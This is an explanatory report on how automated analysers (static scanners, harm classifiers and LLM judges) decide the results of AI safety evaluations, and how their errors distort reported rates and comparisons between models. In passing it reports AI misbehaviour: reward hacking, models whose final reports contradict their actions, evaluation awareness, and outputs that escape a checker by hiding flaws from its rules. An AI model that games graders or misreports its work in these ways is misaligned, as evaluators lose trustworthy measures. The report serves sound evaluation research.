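# Automated analysers as ground truth in AI safety evaluations

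## How automated tools came to decide safety results

A safety evaluation of an AI system usually reports the rate of unsafe outputs. The evaluator gives the system a large set of inputs, such as requests for dangerous instructions or programming tasks that invite a security mistake, and collects the outputs. In much current work, a second program then classifies each output as safe or unsafe. This program may be a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in code, a classifier that picks out harmful text, or a language model that grades replies against written instructions. In this report, an *analyser* is any of these programs, and a *flag* is an analyser's verdict of "unsafe". Analysers make mistakes, and the published rate includes those mistakes because it is a count of analysers' verdicts.

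Evaluators use programs to score safety tests mainly because the tests produce too much material for people to review easily. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared. In each session, an investigator model probed the model under study in a simulated scenario, sometimes through dozens of separate conversations. A judge model, the earlier Claude Mythos 5, then scored the session on several dozen dimensions, from cooperation with fraud to flattery of the user. Even at ten minutes per session, a person would need about 680 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work, to score one model.

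Government evaluators also cite scalability, and they add consistency, since one grader can apply the same criteria to every model. Both reasons appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guidance warns that deciding to automate pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and it tells them to validate an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. But it mostly concerns capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave, and a great many safety claims rest on these two kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,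 which invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft American guide, described consistent practices in the area as only beginning to emerge.

### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty decades earlier. They use the term *test oracle* for a procedure that decides whether a program responded correctly to an input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Some oracles are simple. If a program squares a number, the oracle multiplies the input by itself and compares the result with the output. A crash is a fault under nearly any specification, so a tool can detect crashes without knowing what the program is for. But most programs have no formal statement of correct behaviour, so a person has to check the results by hand, which limits the usefulness of generating thousands of test inputs automatically.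 The oracle problem is the problem of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and this step has proved harder to automate than the rest of testing.

The problem is acute in safety evaluations of language models because there is no formula for determining whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone build a weapon.

Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against the *ground truth*, which they define as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. They call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is acceptable, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is acceptable. An unsound safety analyser lets some unsafe outputs through, while an incomplete one flags some safe outputs. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

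To check an analyser, evaluators therefore compare it with the best available substitute for ground truth, called a *reference standard*. This is a better but still fallible source of labels, such as a panel of experts or, for code, an actual attack that either works or fails.

### Three kinds of analyser

A *static analyser* examines source code without running it and returns a list of warnings, each typically giving a location and a type of weakness. Security engineers call these programs SAST (static application security testing) tools. The tools usually name weaknesses after the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types.

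The simplest static analysers match patterns. In the programming language C, the function `strcpy` copies text into an area of memory without checking that the text fits, so text that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to that area. A one-line rule can flag every call to `strcpy`, but it will also flag calls in programs that have already checked the length, and it will miss a hand-written loop that makes the same unsafe copy.

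Data-flow tracking goes further and can find weaknesses such as SQL injection. If a web page pastes the name a visitor enters in a form into a database query, a visitor can type query code instead of a name and make the database run it. To find this weakness, the analyser converts the page's code into a graph that shows which statements can follow which and which variables feed into which. It marks the form field as a *source* of untrusted data and the query as a *sink*, a call where untrusted data can do damage. Then it follows the value through each assignment and function call, and warns if any path leads from source to sink without a step that cleans or checks the value.

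Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 static security analysers from the research literature and found data-flow analysis in 169 of them and pattern matching in 40. In 53 of the tools, the data-flow analysis stays inside a single procedure and ignores or approximates calls to others, so it may miss a dangerous value that passes through a helper function. The average tool covers 2.75 of the 161 types of weakness that the tools cover collectively. An empty list of warnings means only that none of the tool's rules matched, so an evaluation that scores the program "secure" on that basis is inferring more than the tool's result shows.

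A *trained harm classifier* takes a model's reply, usually with the prompt, and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the reply is to be harmful. Instead of writing rules for it, developers collect examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores agree with most of the labels. The evaluator picks the threshold at which a reply counts as harmful. For example, if someone asks how to defeat a car's immobiliser and the reply sketches the method without the details, the classifier might return 0.62. That reply would count as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones.

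The third kind, the *LLM judge*, is a general-purpose large language model instructed to grade outputs. It follows a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each grade, and often gives reasons for its grades. It needs no training for the task, so it is easy to set up and alter. Rewriting even one sentence of the rubric creates a different analyser. An evaluation may use several kinds of analyser. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) scored model-written code with static analysis rules and used an LLM judge to decide whether other replies would help a cyberattack.

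*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rubric from the documentation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that shows how grades become a rate. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence, or a state with no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more required a link to a concrete choice. Anthropic published the share of transcripts at 6 or above, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Both percentages depend on the judge's reading of each transcript and on the decision to set the threshold at 6.

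The names for these tools overlap in ordinary usage. For example, one of the "automated classifiers" that Anthropic used to screen training for cheating was the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which looked for attempts to get answers from outside the task. Anthropic also reports that in tasks where a model operates a graphical desktop, model-based classifiers often could not determine whether an action counted as reward hacking, which means earning the task's reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

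### Verdicts against the truth

Any analyser's performance fits in a table with two rows and two columns. For example, an analyser might check 100 outputs, 40 of them unsafe, and flag 38 of the 100.

| | In fact unsafe | In fact safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *true unsafe rate*, θ, is 40%, and the *reported rate*, p, is 38%. The two happen to be close here, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the 6 false alarms offset most of the 8 misses.

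*Sensitivity* (s), which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe outputs that the analyser flags. Here it flags 32 of 40, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of safe outputs that it flags, which here is 6 of 60, or 10%. In the testers' sense, a perfectly sound analyser would have a sensitivity of 100%, and a perfectly complete one would have a false-alarm rate of zero.

*Youden's J* is s − f, which here gives 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A perfect analyser scores 1. An analyser that flags by tossing a coin scores 0, because it flags half the unsafe outputs and half the safe ones, and one that flags everything also scores 0. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead when unsafe outputs are rare. If only 10 outputs in 100 are unsafe, a tool that never flags anything is right 90 times out of 100, but its J is 0.

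*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact unsafe, here 32 of 38, or 84%. It shows how far to trust a flag. Precision depends on the outputs being tested as well as on the tool, though people often quote it as if it were a fixed quality of the tool. Here are the results for the same analyser on the first set of outputs and on a second set with only 10 unsafe outputs in 100.

| | θ = 40% | θ = 10% |
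|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Unsafe and missed | 8 | 2 |
| Safe and flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Safe and not flagged | 54 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 84% | 47% |

Precision has dropped from 84% to 47% with no change in the tool, because the second set has fewer unsafe outputs to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake. Sensitivity is calculated only from the unsafe outputs, so having fewer of them does not in itself change it. But if the 10 that remain are the subtle cases, which the analyser tended to miss from the start, its sensitivity on the second set will be well below 80%.

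All of these measures except the reported rate require the columns of the table, which can't be drawn unless someone determines the true answers, and often nobody does. Among the papers behind their 246 analysers, Hermann and colleagues found that 39 reported recall, nine reported a false-alarm rate, and 182 reported counts of detected vulnerabilities. They suggest that a lack of labelled test code is a likely cause.

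A safety result based on flags alone has the same gap. Suppose an evaluator reports 38 flags in 100 outputs before a safety measure and 17 in 100 after it. The two sets above produce those figures, with the number of unsafe outputs falling from 40 to 10. But the same figures could occur with no gain in safety. If 40 outputs are still unsafe but the measure has changed their wording or style, the analyser might catch only 14 of them and wrongly flag 3 safe ones, which also gives 17 flags.

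Anthropic advises readers to use its audit scores mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. When Anthropic screened training episodes from environments that the models shared, one classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 because the model's final report contradicted what it had done. Anthropic built that classifier for high precision, so it flags only clear-cut cases. A lower rate could therefore mean that a model makes fewer false reports or that its false reports are harder to recognise. Using the same classifier on both models keeps the grading rules constant, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science rightly demands, but the classifier's error rates can still differ between the models.

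In *SoK*, a review of the field, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) call a static analyser's label for generated code "a property of the checker", whereas a passed exploit test is a property of the code itself, at least for the attack it tries. They write that the gains reported for prompting methods validated against static analysers may reflect the checker more than the code. The same doubt applies to classifiers and judges, since a fall in the flagged share after a safety measure may reflect the tool more than any improvement in safety.

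## How a tool's errors enter a reported rate and a reported improvement

Every count of flags has two parts: unsafe outputs that the analyser catches, and safe outputs that it flags by mistake. A share θ of all outputs is unsafe, and the analyser flags a fraction s of those, which adds sθ to the reported rate. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is safe, and the analyser flags a fraction f of it, which adds f(1 − θ). So the reported rate is

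p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = f + (s − f)θ = f + Jθ

The analyser in the earlier tables had s = 0.80 and f = 0.10, so J = 0.70. The equation gives 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 38% for the first set of outputs and 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 17% for the second, matching the tables. Strictly, p is the rate the analyser would report on unlimited similar outputs, and the rate from a test of a few hundred will vary around p by chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for LLM judges that mark answers correct or incorrect.

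### The error in a single rate

As the true rate θ goes from 0 to 100%, the reported rate p changes linearly from f to s. This range is narrow for a weak tool.

CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, is an example. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o and found 39% of them vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, which implies that it flagged about 11% of the safe ones. With s = 0.34 and f = 0.11, a model that wrote only safe code would get a reported rate of 11%, and one that wrote only vulnerable code would get 34%, so any model's reported rate must lie between the two, apart from chance variation.

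Somewhere along the line the reported rate equals the true one. Setting p = θ and solving gives

θ = f / (f + 1 − s)

At a certain true rate of vulnerable programs, an analyser's misses and false alarms are equal in number and cancel in the total. The analyser over-reports when the true rate is lower than this and under-reports when it is higher. For CodeQL on these programs, that rate is about 14%, which is why it flagged only 20% of a set in which 39% were vulnerable.

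Semgrep, the other static analyser in the study, flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the reviewers' figure, because its errors nearly cancelled out. With a sensitivity of 54% and a precision of 52%, it missed roughly 190 vulnerable programs and flagged roughly 210 safe ones. Its false-alarm rate was about 32%, which puts its crossing point at 41%, and that happens to be close to the share of programs the reviewers found vulnerable. Semgrep is no better than CodeQL at detecting a change in that share (its J is 0.22 and CodeQL's is 0.23), even though CodeQL's total was off by half. If a safety measure removed every vulnerability from this code, Semgrep would still flag about 32% of it.

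### Comparisons with stable errors

Now take a model before and after a safety measure, and let the analyser have the same s and f both times. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the reported drop is

p₀ − p₁ = (f + Jθ₀) − (f + Jθ₁) = J(θ₀ − θ₁)

The false-alarm rate cancels, so the reported drop is the true drop multiplied by J. If J is above zero, the reported drop is in the right direction, but it is too small unless the tool is perfect. With CodeQL's error rates, a true fall from 40% to 30% is reported as a fall from 20.2% to 17.9%, which is 2.3 points instead of ten. A true fall from 40% to zero is reported as a fall from 20.2% to 11%, and a reader who did not know about the 11% floor would think that the measure had left about half the problem in place.

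Shrinkage also increases the sample size needed to detect an improvement. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), an evaluator with a perfect analyser needs about 350 outputs in each condition to detect a fall from 40% to 30%. With CodeQL's error rates, the evaluator needs about 4,600 in each condition to detect the same fall.

Papers often state an improvement as a percentage reduction, which stable errors distort differently. The reported percentage reduction is the true one multiplied by Jθ₀ / (f + Jθ₀), the share of the original reported rate that lies above the floor f. For CodeQL at a true original rate of 40%, this factor is 0.46, so a true reduction of 25% appears as 11%, and eliminating all unsafe outputs appears as a 46% reduction. If f were zero, the factor would be 1, and the reported percentage would be exact however many unsafe outputs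 the tool missed.

Medical statisticians know this effect. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire score decided whether each man had reached normal function. In the trial, 48% of men on the drug and 14% on placebo passed the cut-off, a ratio of 3.47. An earlier validation study had found that 12% of men without normal function also passed, so most of the passes in the placebo group were false. After correction, the rates are 43% and 2%. The ratio rises to 18.84, while the difference between the groups rises only from 34 percentage points to 41.

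Even a very small false-alarm rate can distort a comparison between two groups. The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* compare the odds of disease in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. With no false alarms and equal sensitivity in both groups, the estimated odds ratio was off by 1% to 3%. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it was 8% to 38% too high, depending on the scenario, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

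Safety evaluations often measure rates so low that even a small false positive rate can distort a comparison between models. The classifier that Anthropic ran over training episodes flagged 0.59% of them for one model and 0.18% for another, a ratio of 3.3. If the classifier wrongly flagged one honest episode in a thousand for both models, the true ratio would be 6.1.

### Comparisons in which the errors change

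The cancellation of f depended on equal error rates before and after. If they differ, which statisticians call *differential error*, the two reported rates are p₀ = f₀ + J₀θ₀ and p₁ = f₁ + J₁θ₁. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting J₀θ₁ to isolate the real gain, gives

p₀ − p₁ = J₀(θ₀ − θ₁) + (J₀ − J₁)θ₁ + (f₀ − f₁)

Only the first term, J₀(θ₀ − θ₁), reflects a change in safety. It is the true drop, shrunk as before. The second, (J₀ − J₁)θ₁, is the tool's loss of discrimination multiplied by the share of outputs that are still unsafe. It is positive when the remaining unsafe outputs have become harder to tell from safe ones. The third, f₀ − f₁, is the change in the floor, which lowers the reported rate if safe outputs now trigger fewer false alarms.

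Each row of the table below starts from CodeQL's error rates and a true unsafe rate of 40%. The last three columns are in percentage points and add up to the reported drop.

| What changes | True rate | Reported rate | J₀(θ₀ − θ₁) | (J₀ − J₁)θ₁ | f₀ − f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety improves, errors stable | 40% → 30% | 20.2% → 17.9% | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only s changes, 0.34 → 0.20 | 40% → 40% | 20.2% → 14.6% | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
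| Only f changes, 0.11 → 0.05 | 40% → 40% | 20.2% → 16.6% | 0 | −2.4 | 6.0 |
| Safety improves and s rises, 0.34 → 0.42 | 40% → 30% | 20.2% → 20.3% | 2.3 | −2.4 | 0 |

The fall in sensitivity from 0.34 to 0.20 produces a larger reported improvement than the real ten-point gain does. Sensitivity could fall this way if a security prompt led the model to move its dangerous database calls into helper functions that the analyser does not follow. The code would be as exploitable as before, but the reported rate would be 28% lower, at 14.6%. An evaluator who assumed that the analyser's error rates had not changed would calculate from this figure that the true rate had dropped from 40% to under 16%.

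In the bottom row, the measure removes a quarter of the unsafe programs, but the reported rate does not fall because the remaining unsafe programs are the blatant ones, which the tool finds more easily.

Since J is s − f, a change in the false-alarm rate shows up in two columns of the table. Grouping the error terms by s and f instead gives the same total in a form that is easier to reason with:

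(s₀ − s₁)θ₁ + (f₀ − f₁)(1 − θ₁)

The false-alarm rate f applies only to safe outputs. Most outputs are safe after a successful safety measure, so even a small change in f can shift the reported rate substantially. If 5% of outputs are still unsafe, a one-point change in f shifts the reported rate as much as a 19-point change in the sensitivity s, which applies only to unsafe outputs.

The error terms can also outweigh a real gain and turn it into a reported loss. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a small change in a good judge's error rate is enough. Put in terms of flags, the judge in its example catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, so J is 0.85. A change to the product lowers the true share of bad replies from 37% to 35%. If the judge wrongly flags 13% of the new version's good replies, the reported share of bad replies rises by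 0.25 percentage points. In general, a real gain is reported as a loss when the error terms are negative and larger in size than J₀(θ₀ − θ₁).

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, traces this algebra to a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross on misclassification in two-by-two tables, and notes that language-model evaluations rarely report the version that applies to comparisons.

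### Whether an imperfect tool is good enough for comparing models

Evaluators who know that their tool makes mistakes often defend it as good enough for comparing models. They argue that the same tool scores every model, so its mistakes affect all of them alike and the ranking comes out right. Bhatt and colleagues took a similar position in 2023. They labelled 50 completions per programming language by hand and found that their static analysis rules had a precision of 96% and a sensitivity of 79%. They granted that the result "isn't perfect" but believed it was sufficient to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code across hundreds of test cases.

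The argument is correct when s and f are the same for every system in the comparison. The formula for stable errors then applies, and any tool with J above zero ranks the systems correctly, apart from chance. But the same tool's error rates can differ between systems, because they also depend on what the models write.

The defence does not need error rates to be exactly equal. The reported direction is correct as long as the error terms are too small to cancel J₀(θ₀ − θ₁), so a strong tool and a large gap leave more room for error rates to differ. For a true fall from 40% to 30%, a rise of 3.3 points in CodeQL's false-alarm rate would cancel the reported gain, as would a rise of 7.7 points in its sensitivity. The rules of Bhatt and colleagues leave much more room. If their precision held across the whole benchmark, where the rules flagged about 30% of completions, f would be about 2% and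 J about 0.77. It would then take a rise of 11 points in f to cancel the same gain, and no rise in s could do it. The defence is therefore reasonable for these rules when the gap between models is wide, but weaker when it is narrow. Bhatt and colleagues also gave error rates by language and overall, not by model, although one of their main findings was that models better at coding were flagged more often.

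A single accuracy figure cannot show that the condition holds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with *attack success rates*, the share of adversarial prompts whose replies the judge marks as harmful. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those numbers imply s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second, so J is 0.60 for both. The judge flags the second system's replies more readily, whether or not they are harmful. Extra false alarms and extra correct flags each account for 7 points of the 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published case in which two judges often marked a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake on other models.

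Even a careful validation study can hide differences in a judge's errors between methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on safety training, used GPT-4o-mini to judge harm and compared it with two annotators on 200 responses from models with no safety training, with standard training and with the new method. The judge had flagged 100 of the responses, and the annotators found 112 unsafe. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild under-estimates "for every method", but the pooled count does not establish that. Even if every rate were an under-estimate, the size of the error could differ between methods. And a judge with fixed error rates, including some false alarms, stops under-reporting once the true rate drops below its crossing point, where false alarms and misses cancel out, which is most likely to happen for the method that works best.

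Crayton's own data show the defence partly succeeding. He asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure, and used an automatic pipeline to count unsupported claims. Against a reference rater, the pipeline scored 0.916 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though with 48 replies per prompt a statistical test could not rule out equal rates. Crayton then rated 300 matched cases under each of four prompts. In the pipeline's ratings, telling the model that the user trusted its knowledge appeared to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. In the reference rater's, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. A second difference fell from 11.3 points to 7.0, and a third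 barely changed. All three kept their direction, but the first was no longer clearly different from zero. The reference rater was itself a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two automated systems, and the true errors could be larger or smaller.

The defence is most plausible when the systems produce similar outputs and differ mainly in how often they go wrong, and least plausible when the safety measure has used the analyser's own warnings. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports results for guidance based on such warnings. On one benchmark, the guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but an independent security check confirmed a significant gain in only 2 of them.

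Using hundreds of test cases reduces chance variation and, when the tool's error rates are stable, makes up for shrinkage. It does not correct differential error, because the flagged share converges on p as the test grows, and p already includes that error. If CodeQL's sensitivity falls from 0.34 to 0.20 while safety stays the same, as in the earlier case, the expected reported drop is 5.6 points at any test size. A larger test only narrows the interval around that figure.

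| Outputs in each condition | Typical 95% interval for the drop, in points |
|---|---|
| 200 | −1.8 to 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 to 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 to 6.6 |

The true drop is zero. With 200 outputs, the interval still includes zero, but with 10,000 the evaluator has a precise estimate of an improvement that never happened. Schultzberg notes that adding tasks makes the biased conclusion more precise without reducing the bias.

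Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing on real data, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B answered correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen (95% interval, 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

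## Static analysers judging the security of model-written code

When a static analyser makes a mistake, a reader can often find the line of code responsible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, give this fragment of C as an example of a false alarm from CodeQL:

```c
char buf[100];
double x = ((double) rand()) / RAND_MAX;
sprintf(buf, "%.2f", x);
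```

Like `strcpy`, the function `sprintf` doesn't check that the text it writes will fit. Here it writes a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, such as "0.73". This text needs five bytes, including one that marks its end, and the buffer holds 100, so the overflow that CodeQL reported cannot happen. To rule out the overflow, a tool has to work out the range of `x` and the length of the printed result.

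Misses are common where a flaw leaves no pattern to match. In this invented example, a web page lets users change their email address:

```python
@app.route("/change_email", methods=["POST"])
def change_email():
    user = User.query.get(request.form["user_id"])
    user.email = request.form["new_email"]
    db.session.commit()
    return "Email changed"
```

Anyone who submits another person's user number can redirect that person's email, and probably take over the account with a password reset. Each line of the code is ordinary, and the flaw is a missing check that the visitor owns the account. The code doesn't specify who is allowed to change what. A rule could flag every page that writes to the database without a login check, but it would also flag sign-up pages.

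A static analyser finds only the weaknesses its queries can detect. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven coding assistants and used CodeQL to check the code for twelve types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six types, and the researchers had no query for three of those six. They then asked GPT-4o to look for the same six types, and it reported 436 instances, including 210 of badly protected passwords and 16 of missing authentication. GPT-4o also makes errors, so 436 is not a reliable count of the weaknesses CodeQL missed.

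Code that looks like a defence can also contain a flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that checks a web address against a pattern meant to allow redirects only to example.com. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass, but a browser treats `example.com` as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o often offered this code as secure, and the static analysers did not flag it.

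The last case is safe code in an unfamiliar form:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
if not set(name) <= set(string.ascii_letters):
    abort(400)
return send_file(f"images/{name}.png")
```

Without the check in the middle, a visitor could request a name like `../../secret` and reach files outside the images folder, a weakness called path traversal. In tests by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL correctly flagged a program from Gemini that put the visitor's text straight into the path. It correctly passed one from IBM's watsonx that used `send_from_directory`, a library function that blocks access to files outside the folder. The code above is also safe, since it rejects any name that contains a dot or a slash. But the visitor's text still flows into a file path, so a data-flow tool will report it unless its rules recognise that comparison as a check. Tool developers can list the popular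 library functions in those rules, but not every check a model might write itself.

Hermann and colleagues found that the limitations developers report most often are over-approximation, where the tool treats impossible behaviour as possible, and under-approximation, where it ignores behaviour that can occur. Many tools also do not analyse code that a program loads or generates while it runs. They miss still more when the program is incomplete. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports that a static analyser given partial code found 6.3% of the command injection flaws and 1.4% of the places where a program used a pointer that might be null. These misses matter for evaluations because models often answer with a fragment of code.

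### CyberSecEval and its detector

CyberSecEval, which Meta released in December 2023, used a static analyser to grade code from seven models. Bhatt and colleagues designed the analyser to handle incomplete code and built it from 189 rules covering 50 types of weakness in eight languages. It achieved 96% precision and 79% sensitivity on about 400 hand-labelled completions, 50 per language, which they considered sufficient.

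The overall figures are more reliable than those for any one language, given the sample size. If the detector flagged about 30% of the labelled completions, as it did across the benchmark, roughly 146 of the 400 were insecure, and the 79% figure has a margin of about plus or minus seven points. A single language would have had about 18 insecure completions and a margin of 19 points.

Two choices in the design also made high scores easier to reach. First, the detector flags insecure coding practices, meaning any habit that carries a security risk, rather than specific vulnerabilities. By that definition, flagging the harmless `sprintf` call might well be correct. Second, Bhatt and colleagues used the detector to create the test tasks. They ran it over open-source code and asked each model either to continue from the ten lines before a flagged passage or to write code from a description of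 the passage. The tasks were therefore geared towards mistakes for which the detector already had rules. A missing authorisation check would seldom have come up, so the 79% is weak evidence about flaws of that kind.

The same design makes it harder to interpret one of the benchmark's main findings, that models better at coding wrote insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues measured coding quality by how closely a completion resembled the original open-source code, which they had chosen because the detector found an insecure practice in it. A model that reproduced the original more closely would tend to score higher on quality and also repeat the insecure line. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that better models learn more bad habits from their training data. That may be true, but the quality measure alone could produce some of the correlation.

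*LLM-CSEC* (2025) scored model-written C and C++ with CodeQL, the commercial analyser Snyk Code, and CodeShield, another tool from Meta's Purple Llama initiative.

### 1,080 programs checked by hand

Firouzi and Ghafari first surveyed papers that leading software engineering venues published in 2025. Eight of the nine papers on secure code generation used static analysers to score the code, most often CodeQL and Bandit, a scanner for Python. Four of the nine involved no human inspection. Those that did rarely reported how often the reviewers disagreed with the tools. One study had reviewers discard false alarms from the tools' warnings, but this does not catch vulnerabilities the tools missed.

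In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), too, an expert checked only flagged code and found a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. The paper calls its results conservative because it compares rates between models, but without a check of the unflagged code, the tools' sensitivity is unknown for every model.

To measure both kinds of error, Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 existing Python programs that GPT-4o had written, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one type of weakness. GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own code, a technique that earlier work had found to give the most secure results. One reviewer examined every program for the target weakness, and another independently examined one program from each task. Their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94), and a faculty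 expert settled any disagreements they could not resolve.

The 39% found vulnerable come to about 421 programs, which leaves about 659 safe. The table below converts each tool's recall and precision into counts. For example, 67% of CodeQL's flags were correct, which gives 143 correct flags and 71 wrong ones. It therefore wrongly flagged 11% of the safe programs. The last column counts a program as flagged only when both tools flag it (recall 0.30, precision 0.76).

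| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Both tools flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 143 | 227 | 126 |
| Vulnerable and missed | 278 | 194 | 295 |
| Safe and flagged | 71 | 210 | 40 |
| Safe and not flagged | 588 | 449 | 619 |
| Share rated secure | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Youden's J | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Semgrep got 404 verdicts wrong. It rated 60% of programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, only because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms nearly cancelled out. Firouzi and Ghafari state that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers', but the precision and recall figures they report imply 63% and 68%. By either count, Semgrep did little better than a tool that never flags anything, which would have been right about the 61% of programs the reviewers judged secure.

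Using the two tools together hardly helps. Requiring both to flag a program gives a J of 0.24. Accepting a flag from either one catches 244 of the vulnerable programs but also flags 241 safe ones, for a J of 0.21. The tools mostly find the same flaws: Semgrep also flagged 126 of the 143 vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught, and both missed 177, or 42% of the total. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* takes consistent patterns from CodeQL and Semgrep as confirmation that the patterns come from the models and not from a tool. The overlap weakens that argument, because tools with the same blind spots can agree and both be wrong.

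The false-alarm rates are less certain than the sensitivities because the reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness. The tools often reported other types of weakness, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. If the published precision counts them as errors, some of Semgrep's 210 false alarms may be real weaknesses.

### Four security methods under several analysers

With J values this low, a static analyser gives little evidence about whether a method for making models write safer code has worked. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, re-examined four such methods. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens towards secure code as it writes. PromSec scans the finished code with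 an analyser such as Bandit, repairs the code, and rewrites the prompt to match the repaired version, repeating until the analyser flags nothing.

Earlier evaluations mostly measured security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and tested whether the code worked on a different set. Dai and colleagues applied both checks to the same code, on more than 2,300 Python tasks, and added two more static analysers, Bandit and Bearer.

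CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure with or without the methods, so it could show almost no improvement. Bearer and Bandit gave ratings about 25 points lower for most models, and sometimes contradicted each other. On one set of tasks, Bearer rated the code from two models less secure with PromSec than without it, while Bandit rated it more secure. The results for PromSec with two OpenAI models on the other set, BigCodeBench, are below.

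| Share of programs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | with PromSec | GPT-4o | with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| No flag from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| No flag from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Passes all tests, no flag from any tool | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

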